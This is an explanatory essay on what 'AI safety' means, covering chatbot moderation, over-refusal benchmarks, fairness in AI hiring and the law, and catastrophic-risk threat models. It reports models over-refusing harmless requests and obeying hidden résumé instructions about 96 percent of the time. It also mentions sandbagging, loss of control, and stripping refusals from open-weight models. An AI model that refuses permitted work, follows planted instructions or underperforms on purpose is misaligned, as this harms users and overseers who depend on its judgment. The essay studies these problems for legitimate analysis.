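A chatbot company also begins with a written policy, usually a public page of forbidden uses and a longer set of instructions for training. But its own product writes the text, so the company can stop a bad reply before anyone reads it and has a harder time blaming a user for what it says. The fingerprint databases help little because a chatbot writes a new answer each time.

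Developers control what a language model says mostly through training. After the first round, the model only continues text, whether that text is a cake recipe or a bomb recipe. Developers then train it on example requests with good replies, including polite refusals. In a further round, people or other AI models compare several replies to the same request, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Because the model learns to refuse from examples, it can fail to refuse a harmful request that is unlike any of them.

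Early refusal training taught models to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones. That works badly when a nurse and a poisoner might ask the same question about a pesticide. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI began to train models on the safety of their answers instead. A model trained this way might explain the symptoms and treatment of pesticide poisoning but leave out how to administer a fatal dose unnoticed. OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning model scored better on safety than its predecessor o3 in every category of harm and was also more helpful.

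Many companies add separate filters that check the conversation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one such system. The developers write rules about what is allowed (college chemistry homework) and what isn't (making certain banned chemicals), have an AI generate many examples of each, and train a small model to tell them apart. The first version checked prompts and replies separately, and increased computation by 23.7 percent. The second version starts with a probe that needs little computation and reads the chatbot's internal activity during each exchange. Only exchanges the probe flags as suspicious go to a slower classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. This version increases computation by about 1 percent.

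Content moderation mostly lost its appeals step in the move from platforms to chatbots. A user whose account is banned can often ask for a review, but a user whose question is refused can usually do little except rephrase it or click a thumbs-down button.

### Which rules are about speech

Safety tests for chatbots are organized by hazard category, and the categories mix physical danger with harm from speech itself. AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, has twelve categories. Violent crime, sex crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction all involve physical danger. With hate, defamation and sexual content, the harm comes from somebody reading, seeing or believing the output. Privacy, intellectual property and non-violent crime such as fraud fit neither group well. The last category, specialized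 advice, covers bad answers about health, money, law and elections, and some of these can be physically dangerous, since a false statement about a drug dose can kill somebody. Misinformation has no category of its own, though many companies' policies restrict it.

Hate speech and politics can be a small part of the work, though public arguments about chatbots tend to concern them. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 67 percent of the safety-related prompts fell under "illicit", meaning help with wrongdoing. The rest included erotic content, hateful content and "sensitive information", which covers leaks of personal data, defamation and political manipulation.

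The two kinds of rule need different justifications. A rule against explaining how to culture a pathogen depends on a technical judgment about whether the explanation would help someone do it, while a rule against hateful jokes depends on a judgment about which jokes are hateful, and many well-informed people may disagree with that judgment.

### A million prompts

Any filter lets some harmful requests through and blocks some innocent ones. When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be innocent.

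Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, of which 100 are harmful. The filter catches 95 of these and wrongly blocks only 0.38 percent of the harmless prompts. It therefore blocks about 3,800 harmless prompts, or 40 for every harmful one it catches.

The error rates in the example are realistic. Anthropic's first classifiers stopped about 95 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have got past Claude's training, and refusals of harmless queries rose by 0.38 percentage points. That rise, about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, could have been chance. Anthropic's newer system wrongly refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. That rate would cut the number of harmless prompts blocked in the example to 500, which is still more than five for each harmful prompt blocked. To block fewer harmless prompts than harmful ones, the filter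 would have to block fewer than one harmless prompt in 10,000.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that 100 of the million prompts are harmful. If 1,000 were harmful, the newer filter would stop 950 of them and about 500 innocent ones. The same filter can therefore block mostly harmful prompts on a service that attracts attackers and mostly innocent ones in a homework app.

Checking exchanges in two stages reduces mistaken refusals. If the lightweight probe flags 5 percent of about a million harmless exchanges, or 50,000, and the slower classifier wrongly confirms 1 percent of those, only about 500 are refused. The probe can be set to flag exchanges readily because its false alarms only use computing time unless the classifier confirms them.

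Whether refusing five innocent requests for each harmful one stopped is too many depends on what the harmful requests are for. If a wrong refusal wastes a dollar's worth of somebody's time, stopping each harmful request costs about $5. That is well worth it if the request could help start an epidemic, but probably not if it is for a rude limerick. Stricter settings can also block many more innocent requests for each additional harmful one they catch. If a more sensitive setting would catch 99 of the 100 harmful prompts, four more than before, but block 5,000 more innocent ones, that is 1,250 more wrong refusals for each additional harmful prompt caught.

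### How often chatbots refuse harmless requests

Researchers call these mistakes over-refusal. XSTest, published in 2023, was the first benchmark for it and consists of 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of them outright. In 2024, OR-Bench compared 32 models using 80,000 prompts. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too, which suggested that developers were making models safer in ways that also made them less useful.

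XSTest is now close to solved. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on ten public benchmarks in August 2026. The models refused 0.4 to 2.8 percent of the prompts in XSTest, 6.2 to 32.8 percent in the hard part of OR-Bench, and 15.2 to 45.2 percent in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests. These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because the benchmarks are made up of harmless prompts chosen to look harmful.

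Jordan also separated the model's own refusals from those of the filter around it. Across all 7,664 prompts, some of them truly harmful, Claude Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, and Anthropic's filter stopped another 794 prompts before or during the answer. The other models' filters blocked far fewer prompts or none. The 6.2 percent refusal rate on hard OR-Bench prompts covers only Opus 5's own refusals. The filter blocked a further 17.4 percent of those prompts, so a count of the model's refusals alone misses most of the over-refusal.

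Companies' choices about what their models should refuse differ widely in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) gave 19 models sets of three nearly identical protein-design tasks. In each set, one task concerned an ordinary human protein, one a riskier organism such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and one a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated pathogens. The table gives the refusal rates for the safest and the riskiest tasks.

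| Model | Human protein | Toxin or dangerous pathogen | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 |

The last column measures judgment better than the refusal rate does, because the difference is near zero both for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. Grok did best by that measure. Claude 4.6 already refused all of the riskiest tasks, and 4.7 did worse because it refused many more of the harmless ones. But even the riskiest tasks had a legitimate research purpose, so refusing all of them isn't obviously correct. On a separate set of 15 requests with no such purpose, Gemini refused 96 percent of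 the time, while Mistral Large 3 refused once in 75 attempts.

Anthropic knowingly accepted a great deal of over-refusal when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company blocked almost all biology queries at first, because the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon and a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocked users got an answer from a less capable Claude model instead of a refusal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. Anthropic said that such switches occurred in under 5 percent of sessions across all topics. In August it retrained the filter, which cut the biology switches by about 85 percent in its own tests, though professional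 work in virology and toxicology still went to the weaker model.

The journalist who asked about protein encountered a content safety filter used to reduce catastrophic risk. Users can easily mistake a filter against bioweapons for one against bad language because the two look much the same to them.

### Online safety laws

Governments have begun to write some of these duties into law. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies mainly to search engines and to services where users can encounter one another's content. These companies must assess the risk of illegal content, such as terrorist material, fraud and child sexual abuse images, take steps to reduce that risk, and remove such content when they learn of it. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from material that is legal for adults, including pornography and encouragement of suicide. Ofcom enforces the Act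 and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is more. An earlier draft would also have made the largest platforms address "legal but harmful" content for adults, but the government dropped that requirement in 2022 after objections about free speech.

Parliament designed the Act for platforms, so it covers chatbots unevenly. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act applies to services that let users share a chatbot's output with other users or create characters for others to talk to, to chatbots that search the web, and to services that generate pornography. A chatbot that only talks privately with one person and doesn't search could fall outside it. The Act might therefore protect the hypothetical boy whose chatbot encouraged him to hurt himself if he used one app, but not if he had the same conversation on another.

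This gap became a public issue in January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to undress women and children in photographs. Ofcom opened an investigation of X, where the pictures had circulated, but said it could not investigate the making of such images in the separate Grok app. The following month the government promised to extend the illegal-content duties to all chatbots.

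The EU went further and banned a type of tool, the "nudification" app, which generates a fake nude from an ordinary photograph of someone. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has prohibited such apps, along with AI systems for generating child sexual abuse material. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, also added this ban. The Act's fines for prohibited practices go up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Unlike most content rules, the ban on nudification apps protects a person who may never have used the product and whose objection has nothing to do with anyone's opinions.

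The United States has no general online safety act, and the First Amendment would make one difficult, but it has narrower laws. Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, including those made with AI, within 48 hours of a victim's request. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users.

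### Who writes the policy

Much of what chatbots refuse to write is legal, and the company alone decides whether to allow it. Private companies are generally free to make these choices, because the First Amendment restrains the government and lets companies choose what they publish. Some critics say that officials have been steering those choices, which would make the refusals state censorship. The objection in principle, which doesn't depend on government involvement, is that a few unelected companies decide what hundreds of millions of people can get a machine to write.

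De, Lima and Zou (2026) make a similar complaint in *What is Safety?*, although they want more attention to equity and justice rather than fewer rules. They object that the companies spreading the technology also define what counts as acceptable. They analyzed 75 safety documents from three AI companies and found that the companies spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments without making clear who would answer for a failure.

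An author whose essay is deleted by a platform can still publish it elsewhere, but if a chatbot refuses to help draft the essay, it may never exist, and only the user will know. Users also can't easily tell whether a refusal is a policy or a malfunction. Isackson (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, complains that Google's Gemini refused a question in French about a Russian journalist's remarks on unrest in Paris, then freely answered a similar question in English. One such case is weak evidence of political intent, since filters are often erratic across languages, but it is better evidence that users have no way to find out why they were refused.

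The usual reply is that no chatbot is neutral, because people choose its training text and decide which replies to reward. Even a company that removes every refusal has made a choice about what its product will say. Google made a poor choice in 2024 when its image generator put people of implausible races into historical scenes, but drawing only white people would also have been a choice. Axios observed that people who think censorship is more dangerous than hate speech can call removing guardrails a form of safety. Some material, especially sexual images of children, is illegal almost everywhere, so hardly anyone favors no control at all.

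This reply correctly shows that a company needs some policy, but it doesn't justify any particular rule about jokes, elections or immigration. A company that is asked about its rules on jokes doesn't answer the question by pointing to pathogens. Publishing the rules helps because people can then argue about the text, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published the long documents that guide their models' behavior. Giving adults settings for tone or sexual content would let them make some of the decisions themselves.

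Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, go furthest toward meeting the objection. A user who dislikes a model's refusals can remove them with further training, often cheaply, but the same method also works on refusals about pathogens.

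## Safety as fair treatment

Unfair treatment usually shows up only in averages, as with the hypothetical chatbot that served dialect speakers badly. There may be a good reason to reject one loan applicant, even if a bank's software rejects applicants from one group far more often than equally qualified applicants from another. Fairness researchers look for groups that get worse treatment or less accurate results from systems that screen job applicants, set credit terms, identify suspects for the police or help doctors diagnose patients.

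Unfair treatment often results from a design decision that looked harmless. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for illness. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were, even though it did not use race as an input. The researchers calculated that correcting the fault would raise the share of chosen patients who were Black from about 18 to 47 percent.

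### Two measures that conflict

Under *demographic parity*, a fair system selects the same share of every group. Under *equal error rates*, it wrongly rejects the same share of each group's members who should be selected, and wrongly selects the same share of each group's members who should be rejected.

American employment law uses a loose version of demographic parity, the *four-fifths rule*, which comes from federal guidelines issued in 1978. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the result is below 0.8, federal agencies generally treat it as evidence that the hiring practice disadvantages the group.

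Suppose a company's AI filter screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. For reasons outside the company's control, such as which schools people could attend, 60 applicants in group A and 40 in group B are qualified. In both groups, the filter passes 90 percent of the qualified applicants and 10 percent of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
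| Qualified | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and passed | 54 | 36 |
| Unqualified but passed | 4 | 6 |
| Total passed | 58 | 42 |

The filter has equal error rates but fails the four-fifths rule, because 42 divided by 58 is about 0.72. Passing five more people from group B would satisfy the rule, and passing 16 more would achieve demographic parity. Since the filter rejected only four qualified people in group B, at least 12 of those 16 would be unqualified. The filter would then pass at least 30 percent of the unqualified applicants in group B and 10 percent of those in group A, so its error rates would no longer be equal.

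A more accurate filter would not remove the conflict. If error rates are the same for both groups, the gap between their selection rates is (a − b) × (t − f), where a and b are the qualified shares of the two groups, t is the share of qualified people who pass and f is the share of unqualified people who pass. Here the gap is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percentage points. It disappears only if the groups are equally qualified or if t equals f, which would make the filter no better than random selection. A perfect filter would pass 60 people from one group and 40 from the other, and would fail the four-fifths rule by more than this filter does.

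The choice between the measures depends partly on how far one trusts the judgments of who is "qualified". If the company's records of good employees come from managers who underrated group B, a filter with equal error rates will copy their prejudice. Demographic parity doesn't depend on those records, but a company could achieve it by choosing carefully in group A and at random in group B.

An employer whose filter fails the four-fifths rule can still defend it in court by showing that it measures something the job requires. The applicants can answer that a less discriminatory method would work equally well. The employer can't lower the passing score for group B, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting test scores by race or sex.

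### Gender Shades and COMPAS

Two studies did much to establish the field. In one of them, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from African and European countries. None of the programs misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

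Two years earlier, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. They found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not charged with a new crime within two years, COMPAS had labeled 45 percent of Black people as higher-risk but only 23 percent of white people. ProPublica's figures were correct, but so were those of the software's maker, Northpointe, which replied that its scores meant much the same for both groups because roughly six in ten of the people labeled higher-risk, Black or white, were later charged with a new crime.

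Researchers soon proved that an imperfect tool can't satisfy both sides when one group has a higher rate of new charges. Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 100 people. In each group, 60 percent of the people it flags will face a new charge, and it flags 60 percent of those who will. If 50 people in one group will be charged, the tool flags 30 of them and wrongly flags 20 of the other 50, or 40 percent. If 40 people in the other group will be charged, it flags 24 of them and wrongly flags 16 of the other 60, or 27 percent. The proof doesn't establish which kind of equality a court should prefer. The records may also be skewed, because new charges depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

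### Applicants who differ only in name

Researchers have tested language models with a method that economists developed to test human employers. They submit fictitious job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which suggests a race or sex. In a well-known American experiment of 2004, applications with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

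Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 such pairs each, matched to real entry-level job postings. The models had to decide whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose white names 2.1 percentage points more often than Black names, a wider gap than the 1.6 points in a field experiment at 108 large companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favored women. A single model is weak evidence about 2023 models, but the later pattern appeared in models from eight companies. Training against bias may have overcorrected.

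A gap of 2.1 percentage points is larger in relative terms when fewer applicants pass. If a model passes 50 percent of white applicants and 47.9 percent of Black applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.96, which easily meets the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. If it passes 7 percent of white applicants and 4.9 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7, which does not meet it.

Gaps between groups can also grow when a test looks more like real hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet not to discriminate, and in simple tests the models mostly complied. When the researchers added details such as a real company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Any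 gap favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The models justified their decisions in neutral-sounding terms, so a recruiter who read their reasoning would not have noticed the bias.

Karvonen and Marks found a more reliable remedy, which was to edit the models' internal activity. They compared a model's average activity for Black and white applicants to find a direction along which it represents race. They then set its activity for every applicant to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for sex. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points. The method also worked when the only clue to race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college.

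The newest tests have found little discrimination based on people's names. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients. The models rated single cases, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked cases in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a reliable difference once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. Being listed first raised a case by about a tenth of a place in the ranking, at least as much as any demographic effect. The models nearly always identified an undisguised test as a test of bias, so the ranking results come from disguised sets in which the applicants' quality also varied. For lending and emergency care, those results were not precise enough to rule out a small demographic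 penalty.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) also found little or no bias when it tested four models with 210 résumés, using names that suggested race or ethnicity and Indian surnames associated with caste. Hidden instructions in a résumé influenced the models much more than names did. Without protective measures, the models followed them about 96 percent of the time, which rewards applicants who know to add them.

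An applicant's name alone therefore probably makes little difference to the best current models, but that doesn't make AI hiring fair. The filter in the worked example would fail the four-fifths rule even if it ignored names, because the two groups' qualifications differ. Race can also show in other ways, such as dialect. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English, even though the same models gave flattering descriptions of Black people when asked directly.

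### Avoiding the word and claiming it

For years, most people who researched fairness in AI didn't call their work safety. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that people who studied algorithmic bias and surveillance until recently saw themselves as working in entirely separate fields from the small group that worried about catastrophe. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) attributes part of this divide to values. Fairness researchers tend to be egalitarian and to prioritize people who are already the most disadvantaged. Research on catastrophe is mostly utilitarian and aims to protect as many people as possible, including future generations. Many fairness researchers also thought a rogue AI was close to impossible, and the two groups quarreled over money and attention.

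Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, had a political reason to avoid the word "safety". In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) argues that it turns disputes about power into routine administration. If activists can only demand that a system be safe, they end up asking for audits and can't challenge the surveillance of workers that makes it profitable. He compares this with American civil rights policy in the 1940s, when, on one historical account, a promise to protect Black Americans from "lawless" violence led to better-organized police forces and eventually to more people in prison. The comparison is loose, but Chen has a point about audits. An audit of the hiring filter could show whether it meets the four-fifths rule, but not whether software should be screening people at all.

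Others thought giving up the word "safety" was a mistake, because it was attracting money and political attention. In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science*. They observed that big AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with existing harms, and that Britain had just committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced models. They considered the prevailing technical research inadequate and called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies the people and institutions around a system as well as the software. They argued that companies and governments use unchecked technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, so making AI safe has to include protecting those values.

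Technical work is not enough to make AI safe, since even a perfectly aligned system is dangerous in the wrong hands. But a threat to democracy is not necessarily a safety problem. Few people would call election fraud one, for example.

Nelson had already led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covered both safety and civil rights. The White House published it in October 2022, with five principles and no legal force. The first principle is "safe and effective systems". In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) interprets this principle as conventional safety engineering widened to cover harms such as discrimination, with limits on the use of data and independent audits. But the Blueprint has a separate second principle against algorithmic discrimination, so even this broad document did not treat fairness as merely a part of safety. Wang notes that a model that complied with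 the Blueprint could still cause a catastrophe, and that a law against catastrophes would not necessarily stop a model from discriminating.

Nelson told Albergotti that AI safety had always had a broad definition and that the British government was trying to narrow it. That describes the work more accurately than the term "AI safety", which came from people worried about superintelligence. Chen's own institute has since partly sided with Nelson, with a reading list called *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* that puts the *Science* article first.

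### The law retreats from prevention

The main American law against discrimination by AI in hiring is the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that it covers *disparate impact*, meaning practices that shut out a group without measuring ability to do the job, even if the employer intends no harm. Congress wrote this rule into the statute in 1991. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) calls the rule one of the few legal incentives for employers to check that an AI filter works. Charlotte Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, from 2021 to 2025.

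The Trump administration is trying to narrow the rule. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the department would count a disparate impact as illegal only if it suggests a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and would presume that hiring tests are related to the job. Under the older approach, the company in the worked example would have to justify its filter once the applicants showed the disparity. Under the department's reading, the applicants would probably have to show that the filter was irrational or arbitrary.

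Burrows answers that the law forbids only unjustified disparities and protects every race equally. The ban on race-adjusted scores supports her, but an employer that fears a lawsuit over statistics can still change its methods until the numbers look acceptable. Burrows complains that the department gave no evidence of how often employers do this.

Other agencies have followed. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The EEOC plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The government's agenda projected a final rule in November, according to National Law Review, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Neither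 the opinion nor the rescission would repeal the statute, and workers can still sue. In June a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

Some states and cities have their own rules. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has covered AI in employment since January 2026.

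Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, was more ambitious. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", with risk-management programs and impact assessments. These duties resembled what an elevator manufacturer must do before a sale. The law never took effect. The state postponed it until June 30, 2026, and in spring 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, calling the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the state's attorney general then said he would not enforce the law while a replacement was pending.

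Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. State senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said of the original, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time," according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the required risk programs and assessments. DLA Piper (2026) explains that existing anti-discrimination law still applies to automated decisions.

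From January 1, 2027, companies in Colorado must tell people when AI materially influences a decision about matters such as a job, a loan or housing. After a rejection, the company has 30 days to explain the AI's role in plain language, and the applicant can correct false data and ask for a human review (Byte Back, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, objects to the loss of the safety and testing requirements. Business groups still want more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state for at least another 12 months on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

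California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but cover fewer systems. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that they apply only where software substantially replaces human judgment, so a company can avoid them if a qualified person reviews each decision and has the power to change the result. Both states therefore rely on human reviewers, who may offer little protection. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who saw a racially biased AI's recommendations chose the candidates it favored up to 90 percent of the time. Without the AI, participants chose candidates from the different racial groups at equal rates.

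### Harm and justice

Some argue that discrimination is a safety matter because it hurts people. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family because face recognition software had wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a shoplifter on a store video. They held him for about 30 hours. If such errors are more common for Black faces, Black people run a higher risk of wrongful arrest. Bristow and colleagues object that reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing doesn't threaten the safety of the people it affects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want every effort to prevent harm from AI to be judged on its merits, without arbitrary lines between kinds of harm.

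A system can become safer and less fair at the same time. Suppose a program that reads scans misses ten of every 100 cancers in each of two groups, and an update would cut this to two in one group and six in the other. Far fewer people would die of a missed cancer, but members of the second group would now be three times as likely as members of the first to have theirs missed. A safety engineer would install the update at once, and a fairness auditor might too, but the auditor would still object to the gap between the groups. Gao and colleagues cite a similar result from research on mortgage lending, in which machine learning predicted defaults more accurately but widened the differences between racial groups. A system can also become fairer and less safe, since a company could equalize its error rates by making the program worse for the group it serves best.

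Safety engineering accepts some rate of harm, but civil rights law allows no amount of deliberate discrimination. An employer can't excuse rejecting one applicant for her race by pointing to a thousand it treated well. Justice concerns how people stand in relation to one another, which a count of injuries can't fully measure.

Still, safety engineers sometimes care who bears a risk. Some regulators limit both the total number of expected deaths and the risk to the most exposed worker or neighbor. In the hospital software and the face recognition match, the unequal errors were a hazard to health or liberty, and a test of average accuracy could have missed them. Almost any definition of safety would cover discrimination of that kind.

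The hiring filter is different because a rejected applicant loses an opportunity but is rarely injured. She would get no compensation under Europe's new product-liability rules. Civil rights law lets her compare how the filter treats different groups, make the employer justify it, and sue. But she can use that law only after the filter has rejected her, and she may never learn why she was rejected. Colorado's first law would have required the company to check the filter for discrimination before she applied.

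## Safety as the prevention of catastrophe

A rejected job applicant can sue, complain or apply somewhere else, but lawsuits may be useless after a large enough catastrophe. Nearly all safety work on catastrophic risk therefore has to happen beforehand, and the people who do it must decide how much effort to put into preventing something that has never happened.

### Small chances of enormous losses

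Suppose a government can pay for only one of two programs. One would fix a product defect that kills 200 people a year. The other would halve the chance of an AI disaster that kills all 8 billion people alive. If that chance is one in 100,000 a year, the disaster accounts for 80,000 expected deaths a year. Halving the chance prevents 40,000 of them, 200 times as many as fixing the defect. The second program prevents more expected deaths unless the chance of disaster is below one in 20 million a year.

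Extinction is also irreversible, so nobody could learn from it. An annual chance of one in 1,000 adds up to almost 10 percent over a century. Some philosophers, including Bostrom, also count the people who would never be born. If humanity would otherwise last another million years with 100 million births a year, extinction would prevent 100 trillion births. The argument holds without counting them, because the 8 billion people alive today are enough to settle the comparison.

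The obvious objection is that the probability is made up, since there are no accident records to base it on. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In one, he suggested telling governments that AI had a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within 20 years, and in the other he put the existential threat above 50 percent. If one expert's answers can differ that much, the calculation can justify almost any budget. At the extreme, an invented danger with enough imaginary victims would outrank every real one. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger gets a man's wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward.

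Some people who take the danger seriously agree that the measurements are poor. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

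The usual reply is that ignorance doesn't make a probability small. Anyone who rejects the second program on these grounds must be confident that the chance of disaster is below one in 20 million a year, and that estimate has no track record either. Engineers also estimate the likelihood of accidents that have never happened. In 1975 an American government study combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, and concluded that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Neural networks have no parts with known failure rates, so an estimate for AI depends much more on judgment.

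The reply gives a good reason not to ignore the risk, but it doesn't show that any particular program is worth the money. The example assumes the program halves the risk, and the size of that reduction is as hard to know as the risk itself. If the program removed only one ten-thousandth of the risk, it would save eight expected lives a year, and the government should fix the defect instead.

### From threat model to safety case

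Developers rarely try to put a single number on the whole danger. They break the problem into steps, much as the elevator engineers did.

The first step is a *threat model*, which describes who or what could cause the harm and how. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the model to do harm, like the hypothetical user who wanted a pathogen. In loss of control, the model itself does something dangerous that nobody asked for. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) states that Anthropic's safety policy had until then taken effect mainly to address misuse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developer's intentions, and the automation of research, which could speed up AI progress so much that people can no longer check new systems properly.

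The next step is a *dangerous-capability test*. For misuse, a developer might ask 40 people with some biology training to plan a forbidden experiment, letting all of them use the internet but only half use the model. If experts judge nine of the 20 plans made with the model workable, but only two of the 20 made without it, the model helped a great deal. For hacking, testers can give an AI agent some flawed software and see whether it can break in. Testers want to know the most a model can do, so they often switch off its refusals and filters. A low score is ambiguous, because the testers may have used the model clumsily or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A perfect score doesn't show how much more the model could do. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), observes that Anthropic's best tests of research ability now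 have this problem.

A *threshold* is the level of ability at which the developer promises stronger protection. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The thresholds are mostly described in words, such as giving significant help to someone who wants to make a weapon, so a test result seldom settles whether a model has crossed one. Developers also write their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's August report lists new versions of its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defended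 the change as necessary for flexibility. But a promise to stop matters most when keeping it is expensive, which is also when a company will most want flexibility.

Different threats need different safeguards. Filters like the one on Claude Fable 5 can stop a customer who wants help making a weapon, but a thief who copies the model can run it without them, so the developer also needs good computer security. To guard against loss of control, a developer can isolate agents from the internet, monitor what they write and do, and require a person to approve risky actions.

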